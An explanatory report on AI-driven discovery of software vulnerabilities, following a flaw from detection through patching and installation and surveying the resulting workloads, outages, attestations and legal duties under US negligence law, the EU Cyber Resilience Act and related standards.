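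Some open-source projects restrict AI-written code instead. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to ban contributions made with AI tools. A month later, the project behind the operating system NetBSD began to presume that AI-generated code has copyright problems, and its developers now need written approval from the core team to add any. These rules cover how code is written, so a project can follow them and still use AI to search its code for vulnerabilities.

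In January 2026, curl stopped paying people for finding vulnerabilities because the payments attracted poor reports that its team had to check. In February, it moved its reports back to HackerOne, a service for handling them privately, where the team can record who sends bad reports and ban people who abuse the system.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a guide called *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler et al.). The guide compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write plenty of straightforward code but struggle with complex situations and local context. It recommends AI for repairs confined to a few neighbouring lines. For complex flaws, it repeats 1Password's argument that someone who understands a flaw well enough to judge an AI's patch could often have written the patch. This argument is strong when the reviewer has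 to start from nothing, but much weaker when the project has good tests or the reviewer already knows the code.

### What buyers ask their suppliers

The clearest public advice to buyers comes from FS-ISAC, a group through which financial companies share information about cyber threats. Its *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Detection & Remediation Perspectives on Third Parties* has 18 questions for banks to ask their suppliers, with signs of strong and weak answers. One question is whether the supplier uses AI tools to find vulnerabilities, and "No use or evaluation of AI-enabled tools" counts as a red flag.

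The questionnaire, which no bank has to use, mainly tests whether a supplier has thought about AI. A supplier that has evaluated AI tools and decided against them can still give a strong answer to another question if it has documented its reasons. A supplier can also fail by using AI badly, for example by trusting its findings blindly or sending AI-written fixes to customers without testing them.

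FS-ISAC predicts that clients will begin to ask for more evidence and write requirements into contracts, and that suppliers may pass on the cost. It also describes how a company can restrict risky dependencies by having its developers take open-source components only from its own store of approved ones. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, the company knows where it is used and can update it in one place. FS-ISAC refers to "unvetted" components and does not suggest banning everything that no AI has scanned.

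Buyers often can't run the scan themselves. They don't have the code for closed-source products, and a tool's terms may not let them scan open-source components. Johnson reported in CyberScoop that the terms of Anthropic's early preview of Claude Code Security allowed companies to scan only code they owned. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic still describes the later version as a tool for "code you own". Other tools have other terms, but in many cases buyers will have to trust what suppliers say about their own checks.

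### One flaw from discovery to installation

If `store_name` were part of an open-source library, a supplier might use that library in a patient-records program run by a hospital. Finding the faulty length check with an AI scan would be only the first step in the repair. The table lists the remaining steps, with the best available figures for how much work is waiting or how long each step takes. The first four figures are from Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software on 2 November.

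| Step | What has to happen | Backlog or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Found | An AI model flags the length check | 37,966 candidates so far |
| Confirmed | An outside firm shows that the overflow is real | 31,590 candidates not yet reviewed |
| Reported | The library's maintainer gets the report and responds | 1,452 reports without a response |
| Fixed | The maintainer corrects the check | 4,458 reports without a patch |
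| Released | The maintainer publishes a version with the correction | Two of three early examples unreleased when an outsider looked |
| Adopted | The supplier tests the new library and ships it | 60 days on average for smaller suppliers |
| Installed | The hospital installs the supplier's update | Apparently 25 days or more at one US agency |

The largest backlog is of candidate vulnerabilities waiting to be confirmed. In early October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them over six months, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its AI models had added almost 9,000 more by 2 November. At the same rate of review, the remaining 31,590 would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic reviews the most serious candidates first, so a minor flaw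 in a small library might wait a very long time. It also sends some reports to maintainers unchecked. This avoids the queue, but some of the 4,458 reports without a patch may be false alarms as a result.

A fix in the source code doesn't help a hospital that uses the software until the fix is in a release. In February 2026, Joe Malcolm looked up three vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used as examples in an announcement, and asked on a security mailing list why two of them did not appear to be fixed in any release. SRLabs describes this exchange, as well as a repair in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. OpenSC's developers discussed replacing the C function `strcat` partly because scanners flag it. Eli Schwartz, another member of the list, took this to mean that they wanted fewer reports and didn't necessarily think the change would make the code safer. If success were measured by the number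 of patches, this change would count whether or not it made the code safer.

The 60-day figure comes from Black Kite, a company that sells assessments of suppliers' security. It also says these smaller suppliers take 197 days on average to detect a problem. These are a vendor's own figures and may not be typical. For the largest companies, Black Kite gives 14 days for detection and 21 for repair, but it describes these as times the companies "have reduced or will reduce", which mixes results with plans.

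The delays add up when products contain other products. Suppose the records program doesn't use the library directly, but contains a login component that does. If the login component's maker takes 60 days, the supplier of the records program another 60, and the hospital 30, patients' records remain exposed for 150 days after the library's maintainer releases the fix. Attackers can read the fix on the first day. The hospital could limit access to the program in the meantime, but only if it knows the program contains the library. FS-ISAC likewise warns that companies without a clear view of their dependencies will be exposed for longer.

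### The labour and the outages

The later steps can take a lot of work. In the second quarter of 2026, Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors to help some 3,000 of its own technical staff repair vulnerabilities that Mythos and other AI models had found (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, feared that the repairs would otherwise take too long.

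The bank put its costs at over $200 million, but that total includes work on its anti-money-laundering controls, and Moynihan didn't give separate figures, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese trade-news report. At an assumed $100 an hour, 1,000 full-time contractors would cost $4 million a week, or nearly $90 million over five months, so the repairs could easily account for much of the total. Few hospitals or small software makers could afford a similar effort.

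Repairs can also break things. In November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the US for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency had outages the next day. US officials said there was no sign that the outages had a common cause or resulted from attacks, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

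The NSA's outage has the strongest evidence of a link to security patches. In October, researchers used AI to help find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and urgent calls to update followed. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after this patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said that an internal network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts could both be true, since routine maintenance includes installing patches. The outage came 25 days after CNBC reported a global scramble over the PHP flaws, so even an intelligence agency apparently needed weeks to install some of the fixes.

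The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft partly blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks have also blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI found. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn that pressure to patch quickly can cause more downtime. It is plausible that rushed fixes caused these outages, but the companies' own statements don't confirm it.

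More patches could mean more outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage at a particular company, independently of the others, the chance of at least one outage would be about 6% with 60 fixes a month (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) and about 70% with 1,200. The real increase is surely smaller, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update and tests them together, but a company that installs everything at once is taking a bigger risk than it used to.

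As a precaution, companies usually install an update on a few computers first, watch them, and prepare to undo it. The other computers stay exposed in the meantime, so the right delay depends on how easily attackers can reach them. A company might allow an hour for a public web server and a week for a machine on an isolated network. An AI-checking norm based only on how quickly companies install fixes would discourage this precaution.

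The extra work may be temporary. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs in early November that the surge of patches had peaked, according to Hendrix and Faler's list of such remarks. Moynihan also expects the bank's costs to fall. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the first few scans found most of the easy flaws. But the same list includes a newspaper report that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, expects a "vulnerability tsunami" within months. Both views could prove right if the backlog from this year's AI models shrinks and stronger models then create a new one.

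### Who pays when the scan is free

Expecting every program to have an AI check would be hard on volunteers if they had to pay for it. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sent curl its 45 reports in November, gives projects that join free scans by the company's strongest models. Later scans look for flaws in new code and for flaws that earlier scans missed. Nobody at Anthropic checks the reports before sending them, because human review had become the bottleneck, so the maintainers have to sort through them.

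The reports appear to be good. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), professional testers examined 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says AI reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's are now as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He especially likes reports that include a working exploit, because an engineer can check them right away.

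Curl's experience conflicts with this less than it seems to, because most of the reports that its team rejected as vulnerabilities still described real bugs. The testers had also looked only at findings of high or critical severity, while curl received findings of every severity. Anthropic concedes that the reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project is trying to protect against. Projects can reduce this problem by telling the scanner which inputs an attacker might control and how they rate severity.

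If each of 45 reports takes two hours to check, sorting the batch takes 90 hours. Two full-time security engineers could finish it in a little over a week. A volunteer with five hours a week would need 18 weeks and would have no time to fix anything until then.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. Unchecked reports don't start the usual 90-day countdown to publication, and projects can pause these reports at any time. Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, and usually turns away brand-new ones. These limits are sensible because they avoid flooding overworked volunteers with reports. But they also mean the service will mostly miss obscure and understaffed projects, which may need it most.

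Maintainers also need help with the later steps. In August, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers. The grants will pay for patching vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and designing software to prevent whole classes of attack, according to The Next Web (2026). Credits buy AI work, but the time of people who know the code is usually scarcer. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software for cloud computing, suggests that companies should also pay professionals to sort reports and give their own experts time to work on the projects they depend on.

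Google is changing its fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, for the same reason. Kilian and Ingram (*From Finding to Fixing*, 2026) acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities gives maintainers more work, and announce a move towards supplying patches automatically. This will help most with simple flaws. AI agents got only about half of the repairs in PatchBench right, so for flaws of that kind a maintainer would have to examine each patch almost as carefully as the original report.

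Maintainers can also ask for better reports. SRLabs recommends starting work on a finding only if it includes an input that triggers the flaw, a failing test, or an explanation of how an attacker could reach the code. That would have quickly settled many of the arguments about `store_name`, because anyone can test whether a 65,536-byte name crashes the program. This requirement works less well for logic flaws.

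### Abandoned components and shared ones

If buyers begin to insist on AI checks, components that nobody maintains will cause the most trouble. This is still mostly a forecast, but it follows from how such a requirement would work. A scan may find a vulnerability in one of these components, but there is no maintainer to report it to. The company using the component can repair its own copy, switch to a maintained alternative, or have an AI write a replacement, which is much cheaper than writing one used to be.

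Rewriting is a good idea for some components. If a program depends on a stranger's package only to shorten long names, an AI could write the same function in a minute, and the company would have to trust one fewer outsider. Rewriting a video decoder is riskier because it may contain twenty years of corrections for unusual files, many of them undocumented, and a rewrite could lose some of them while adding new flaws. A company should compare the old and new versions on a large collection of real files before it switches.

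Switching to another package has risks too, because an AI asked for an alternative sometimes recommends one that doesn't exist. OWASP reports that attackers watch for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them. Developers should therefore check a package's age, downloads and maintainers before installing it.

Companies that replace a shared library with their own versions also lose some of the benefits of sharing. Suppose 500 companies use the same library, a thorough scan of it costs $2,000, and sorting the results costs $4,000. If each company pays for its own check, they spend $3 million in total, and the maintainer may receive 500 overlapping sets of reports. If they pool their money, they need only $6,000, and one fix protects them all. If each company uses AI to write its own version, an attacker can no longer use one flaw against all 500, but every company has to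 find and fix its own flaws.

Separate versions of small, simple functions are probably fine. For anything that handles encryption, complicated file formats or data from strangers, companies would usually do better to spend the money on the shared library. A norm of checking software with AI could encourage this if buyers accepted one good check of a shared component from all their suppliers, but it would discourage it if each buyer demanded its own check.

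### Depending on a few AI suppliers

If buyers expected software to be checked by AI, software companies would also become more dependent on AI developers. If only two or three models are good enough to satisfy buyers, their developers can decide who gets access, what it costs and which code customers may scan. Access to some of the strongest models has already been very limited, and CNCF told maintainers in April that the developers would not admit every project. But it also said that starting to use AI scans matters more than which model they use, which is good advice for a project that has never had an AI scan.

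Dependence on one model also creates a technical risk. If a company uses the same model to write its code, review it and repair what the review finds, all three stages may miss the kinds of mistakes that model tends to overlook. A second model may miss some of the same mistakes if both were trained on much of the same code.

A compulsory check can also stop work when the AI service is down. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that failed on 11 November. A company that requires an AI's approval to merge code couldn't release an urgent fix during such an outage. It needs an emergency procedure, such as approval by two experienced engineers, followed by an AI check as soon as the service returns.

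OSS-CRS is an open alternative to the suppliers' own products. It is a free framework for building and running AI systems that find and fix bugs. It came out of a US government competition, and OpenSSF has taken it on. The framework organises the search, so projects could share their methods instead of each buying a finished product. They would still need a language model to run it, but with a downloadable one they would not depend on closed suppliers.

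### What a useful attestation would say

Since buyers often can't scan a product themselves, they need some way to judge a supplier's claim to have done so. An attestation is a signed statement by a producer that it built or checked software in a stated way. The signature shows who made the statement, but it can't make the statement true or the check thorough. A buyer therefore needs enough detail to judge the check, as in this invented example:

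| Item | Example | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Library 2.4.1, with a fingerprint of its source code | To confirm that it is the version in the product |
| Model and effort | The model's exact name, 20 scans, 400 million tokens | To judge how hard the search was |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | To know which AI models have come out since |
| Scope | All code that reads network data, but not the image library inside it | To see what nobody checked |
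| Sorting | Two engineers examined all 31 findings and confirmed nine | To know that people acted on the results |
| Open findings | Eight fixed; one moderate flaw due for repair in 2.4.2 | To decide whether to use the product now |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so the buyer can tell whether the supplier checked the same code that it shipped.

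A badge that says only "AI-checked" omits all of this. A supplier could earn it by running a weak model once and ignoring the results. Even a properly earned badge becomes outdated, mainly because the code changes. If developers rewrite 2% of a program each month, about a fifth of it will be new after a year, and one bad line is enough for a flaw like the one in `store_name`. The AI models that attackers use also improve. Downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones within months, so a check with the strongest model in January gives a buyer much less assurance by August. Six months would be a reasonable maximum age for a check of a program that attackers can easily reach, and any substantial change to its code should also trigger a new check.

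A supplier that searches thoroughly will usually have more open findings than one that barely looked, so simply choosing the product with the fewest rewards shallow scans. Buyers can judge a supplier better by how quickly it repairs serious findings, together with an occasional scan by somebody else.

Attackers can also read published findings that are still open, so a supplier can publish only their number and severity and share the details privately with customers who need them. Anthropic's dashboard uses a method that could make such a summary easier to check later. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash of the details, which reveals nothing about the flaw. Once the flaw is public, Anthropic releases the details, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, marked as withdrawn. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

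A supplier that copied this method would need to add random text to each finding before calculating its hash. Otherwise, an attacker could calculate hashes for likely descriptions, such as "buffer overflow in `store_name`", until one matched. Anthropic takes each finding's date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so a buyer who wants proof of when a supplier knew about a flaw should rely on the day the hash became public. A buyer also couldn't tell from the ledger whether the supplier had left out an embarrassing flaw.

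## What law and technical standards demand of software makers

No authority is publicly known to require an AI check or a formal proof for ordinary software. A maker could still be at fault for omitting one, because much of the law that applies uses general terms such as "reasonable care" and "effective" tests. Judges and regulators decide what those terms mean, and they can expect makers to use a new tool before most companies do.

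### How a new device became a duty

The best-known example is a shipping case. In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of that morning's forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but the Montrose and the Hooper missed it because the only radios on board belonged to the crew and didn't work. Only one line of coastal tugs supplied radios at the time.

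In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the US appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though most of the trade didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade already do, but wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned captains of storms they couldn't otherwise know about. A competitor already supplied radios, so the owner couldn't dismiss the idea as eccentric.

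A Washington State court went further in 1974, in Helling v. Carey. Eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held two of them negligent for not giving a young patient the test, which was simple and harmless.

AI checks resemble the tugs' radios in most respects. A basic scan is cheap, some careful makers already use one, and it finds flaws that conventional review has missed for years. Its reliability is more debatable. A maker could point out that curl's maintainers received reports of vulnerabilities that turned out to be ordinary bugs, and that sorting such reports takes work.

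A person suing would also have to show that the missing check would have prevented the harm. This was easy in the tug case because both captains said they would have turned back if they had heard the warning. In a software case, an expert could run an AI model on the old version of the code to see if it finds the flaw. The expert should use a model available to the maker at the time, since a newer one may be more capable or may have been trained on text about the flaw.

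### The cost-benefit test

Hand turned the idea of reasonable care into a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The barge Anna C had broken loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody else was on board to notice the leak.

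Hand called the cost of a precaution B, the probability of an accident P and the resulting loss L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

For an extra precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company faces a 4% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $10 million, and that an AI scan costing $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The scan would reduce the expected loss by 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. That is four times the scan's price, so under Hand's test the company should buy it.

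Now suppose that a formal proof would cut the remaining chance from 2% to 1.5% and cost $3 million. It would save only $50,000 a year, so leaving it out wouldn't be negligent. It would take 60 years to pay for itself, even if the company never had to update it. The answer changes when more is at stake:

| Loss from a break-in | Expected saving from the proof each year | Time for the proof to pay for itself |
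|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | 60 years |
| $100 million | $500,000 | 6 years |
| $1 billion | $5 million | about 7 months |

With a potential loss of $100 million, a proof of a small kernel could therefore be worth buying if the kernel stays the same for ten years, but not if the proof is out of date after two. These figures leave out interest and maintenance. If keeping the proof up to date cost $50,000 a year, the proof would never pay for itself in the first row.

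The scan could also cost more than it saves. If engineers spent $160,000 worth of time each year sorting and fixing what it found, the full cost would be $210,000, slightly more than the saving. Proofs, meanwhile, are getting cheaper. At the $24,000 per library that the Anthropic and Theorem project may have cost, a proof with the same effect on risk would pay for itself in about six months, although most of that project's proofs cover too little of a library to reduce the risk that much.

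Courts seldom have numbers this good, and expert witnesses would dispute every one. The formula is still useful because it includes the losses of everyone the accident might harm, not only the maker's.

The same test applies to victims' own precautions. In Carroll Towing, the barge owner recovered only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking because its attendant was absent. By the same reasoning, a hospital that ignored an important update for a year might recover only part of its losses from the software's maker.

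Many US customers would find it hard to bring such a case. Software contracts usually limit what the maker has to pay, and many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Some cases still go ahead. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed computers around the world in 2024. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have caught the fault by trying the update on a single computer. That test is much more basic than an AI check, so the case is better evidence of whether customers can sue than of which tools a maker must use.

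### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

European law has begun to set security requirements that software makers must meet even if nobody sues them. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but not open-source software supplied non-commercially. From 11 December 2027, when most of the requirements start to apply, makers must ensure that products have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when sold, test their security effectively and regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay during a stated support period. The most serious violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

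One part of the CRA has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires makers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. The duty covers products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

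*CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) depends on what the maker knows, not on whether a flaw exists, and that the CRA doesn't require makers to search everything they have ever sold for flaws. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission considers a maker aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that attackers are exploiting the flaw. If an AI scan finds a flaw that nobody is exploiting, the maker has nothing to report under this rule.

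When a maker finds a vulnerability in a component it uses, the CRA requires it to inform whoever maintains the component. If the maker has written a fix, it must share that too. The draft guidance suggests submitting the fix as a proposed change to the code. The maintainer doesn't have to accept the fix, and the maker has no duty to report the vulnerability to a maintainer if nobody maintains the component any more.

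This rule could greatly help open-source projects, because companies that scan a shared library would have to pass on their fixes. It could also overwhelm these projects with duplicate reports and incompatible fixes if many companies scanned the same library separately.

### Is a flaw "known" if any AI scan would find it?

The CRA doesn't define "known". According to the *CRA Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch FAQ* (2026) from Sorena AI, which sells compliance software, the draft guidance counts an exploitable flaw as known if it is in a prominent public database such as the CVE list. It also counts as known if a researcher reported it privately, the maker's own tests found it, or reliable media covered it prominently. A flaw that an AI scan would have found, but that nobody has looked for, meets none of these conditions.

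Taken alone, this rule gives a maker a reason not to look for vulnerabilities. Suppose two companies want to sell products containing the faulty `store_name` function. The first runs an AI scan, confirms the overflow and has to deal with a known exploitable vulnerability before it can sell the product. The second never scans, so the flaw stays unknown and the rule doesn't stop the sale.

The duty to test effectively is meant to close this gap, but it is much vaguer. A regulator could argue that tests aren't effective if they miss flaws that a cheap AI scan finds at once. A maker could reply that it used fuzzing and rule-based scanners, as most of its competitors did. The T.J. Hooper isn't binding in Europe, but the dispute would raise the same question of whether following common industry practice is enough. The regulator's argument will get stronger as AI checks become cheaper and easier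 to use.

Technical standards may settle this before a court does. If the EU officially recognises a standard for the CRA, regulators will presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), a draft from one of Europe's official standards bodies, covers how makers should handle vulnerabilities. Greenbone's *The Cyber Resilience Act at Two Weeks* reported that two weeks before the reporting duty began, the EU had not officially listed any standards for the CRA. If a later standard recommended AI scans, many companies would run them routinely without any change in the law.

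A flaw listed in an AI report is a known exploitable vulnerability under the CRA only if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. A flaw that works only in a laboratory, or only with settings that the product never uses, doesn't count. Under the draft guidance, makers have time to investigate whether a report is true and applies to their product, but they are expected to do so promptly, so a company with 500 unsorted AI findings probably can't call them all unknown for a year.

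Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) reports that under the Commission's final guidance, published in July, cost, commercial strategy and a maker's appetite for risk do not on their own justify leaving a known vulnerability unfixed. This is stricter than Hand's test, under which the cost of a precaution can be a complete defence. Makers may still delay a fix briefly for a good reason, such as avoiding an unnecessary shutdown of a critical system, but they should record why they waited, who is responsible and when they will review the decision.

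That guidance isn't binding, though regulators are expected to follow it. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had asked for changes, says in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the final version gives makers more flexibility in handling vulnerabilities than the draft did. A maker should therefore check the draft's definition of "known" against the final text before relying on it.

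### When ignorance is not a defence

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the test is instead whether the maker could have discovered the flaw. People can claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, again except for open-source software provided outside a business. According to Freshfields, it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules.

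Suppose `store_name` is part of the software in an insulin pump, and an attacker uses the overflow to stop the pump and injure a patient. The patient has to show that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can presume the defect if the pump didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a violation of the CRA could make the patient's case much easier. The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes, but the maker may owe less if the patient carelessly ignored an update.

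The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a small company can't defend itself by saying it had never heard of AI scans. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

No court has yet applied these rules to AI scans. The likely answers under both laws are as follows:

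| Situation when the product goes on sale | "Known" under the CRA? | Could the maker plead that the flaw was undiscoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| A public CVE describes the flaw | Yes, if attackers could use it in this product | No |
| The maker's AI scan flagged it, but nobody read the report | Probably, after a reasonable time to investigate | No |
| Any common AI model would find it, but the maker ran no scan | Probably not | Probably not |
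| Only an AI model that this maker can't use would find it | No | Unclear |
| No existing method would find it | No | Yes |

The third row matters most for makers that don't scan. The flaw may count as unknown under the CRA but discoverable under the directive, so a company that avoids AI checks to stay ignorant could lose its best defence in court.

The fourth row depends on what "accessible" means. The EU's top court held in 1997, in a case about the previous directive, that knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went on sale. An adviser to the court gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer couldn't be expected to know about. A software maker that was refused access to a restricted AI model could make a similar argument. That argument would be less convincing a few months later, when downloadable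 models had caught up.

It may also become less convincing as access to AI models improves. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission complains that AI developers often don't explain how they choose who may use their strongest models. The Commission planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers should give European organisations access.

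Under the old rules, courts judged a product as it was on the day it went on sale. The new directive also covers the period after that in which the maker still controls the product, typically because it can update it, so flaws that become discoverable in that period count too. Suppose the insulin pump goes on sale in January 2027 with a flaw that no tool can find, and in 2029 a new AI model makes it easy to find. If the maker still supplies updates but hasn't scanned the software again, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw. Makers therefore have a strong legal reason to repeat AI checks when much better models come out.

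The directive leaves out many common losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, or destroyed or corrupted data. A hospital couldn't use it to recover lost income, and a patient whose records were stolen but not destroyed or corrupted would usually have to rely on data-protection law.

### US purchasing rules and NIST guidance

The US government has mostly tried to influence software makers through its own purchasing. After Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden issued an executive order in 2021 on the security of software that federal agencies buy. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to have their suppliers sign a statement that they followed certain secure development practices.

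On the standard form, makers confirmed that they used automated tools, or a comparable process, to check for vulnerabilities before each release. Either an AI scan or a rule-based scan that finds almost nothing would satisfy this. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left each agency to decide how much assurance it needs. Agencies can still ask for the form, so a maker may face different demands from different agencies.

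The practices come from the Secure Software Development Framework, published by the standards agency NIST. It describes the results a software maker should achieve rather than particular products to use. For example, a maker should review its code manually, with analysis tools, or both, and then record and fix any problems found. AI checks and formal proofs both fit easily into the framework, but it requires neither.

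A companion NIST guide from 2021 is more specific, recommending 11 ways for developers to check their software, including automated tests, rule-based scanning, fuzzing and a search for passwords left in the code. Apart from modelling possible threats, nearly all are conventional review. The guide is a good record of what careful developers did just before AI could search code well. A maker that followed every recommendation in 2026 could still have missed the flaws that AI found in Firefox and curl.

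Even without a rule on AI, a supplier can face legal claims for overstating its security. In July 2025, the DNA-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle US government claims that it had sold agencies products with software vulnerabilities while misrepresenting their security. Illumina didn't admit liability. A supplier that promised to check every release with AI and then skipped some checks would run a similar risk.

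### Regulators and insurers

In one of the clearest official statements in favour of AI scans, the European Commission's action plan says organisations should "start using already available AI capabilities", including open-source models, to detect vulnerabilities. Freshfields stresses that the plan creates no new legal duties. But a lawyer could quote the plan as evidence that makers had heard about AI checks by July 2026 and been encouraged to use them.

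The plan gives at least as much attention to repairs. According to the plan, AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is improving faster than its ability to fix them. It also proposes a trial in which companies and governments lend staff or AI tools to important open-source projects. The UK's NCSC is more cautious about AI scans than the Commission is.

Financial regulators require more testing than most other regulators. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, financial companies must have a testing programme that can include vulnerability scans, penetration tests and, where feasible, reviews of source code. The most important firms must also have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. The law doesn't mention AI models, but if real attackers use them, tests without them will become less realistic.

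The US government has encouraged formal verification but not required it. In a 2024 report, the White House recommended memory-safe languages and described formal methods as another way to rule out whole classes of flaws. In guidance for makers of software used in critical infrastructure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA called it a bad practice to start new products in a memory-unsafe language when a memory-safe one would do. Neither document requires makers to prove their software correct.

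Cyber insurers may change behaviour faster than regulators, because they can refuse cover or charge more for it. Around 2021, many began requiring customers to use a second form of identification as well as a password. There is no well-known example yet of an insurer requiring an AI check of source code, but it could make financial sense. If a policy paid half of the $10 million loss in the earlier example, the $50,000 scan would cut the insurer's expected payout by $100,000 a year, so the insurer could pay for the scan itself and still save money.

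A company that exaggerates its precautions to its insurer could lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics company's policy after the company was hacked, arguing that it had misstated where it used a second form of identification. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. If application forms begin to ask whether companies scan their software with AI, applicants should say which programs they scan and how often instead of ticking "yes".

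### Where a proof already counts

In aviation, a proof can replace some required tests. Regulators accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do, and requires the most evidence for software that could cause a crash. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, explains how makers can use formal methods to supply part of that evidence.

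If a function must always limit the angle of a wing flap to 40 degrees, engineers would normally test it with many inputs and measure which parts of the code the tests reached. Under DO-333, they can replace some of those tests with a proof that the limit holds for all inputs. They must show that the proof method never accepts a false claim, and justify every assumption in the proof. They must still run tests on the real hardware, because the proof might use an incorrect model of the processor. Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

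Letting proofs replace some compulsory tests is a sensible model for other industries because it rewards proofs without requiring them. An aircraft maker already has to pay for extensive tests, so replacing some of them with a proof may cost little extra. The maker of a photo-editing program has no compulsory tests to replace and would have to pay the full cost of a proof.

Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, requires formal methods only at the top two of its seven assurance levels, EAL6 and EAL7. At EAL6, the maker has to supply a formal model of the product's security policy. At EAL7, the maker also has to supply a formal description of the product's design, with proofs that parts of the description agree. Even EAL7 doesn't require a machine-checked proof of every line of code, so an EAL7 certificate doesn't mean the whole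 program is formally verified. Few products reach EAL7, and most buyers never ask for it.

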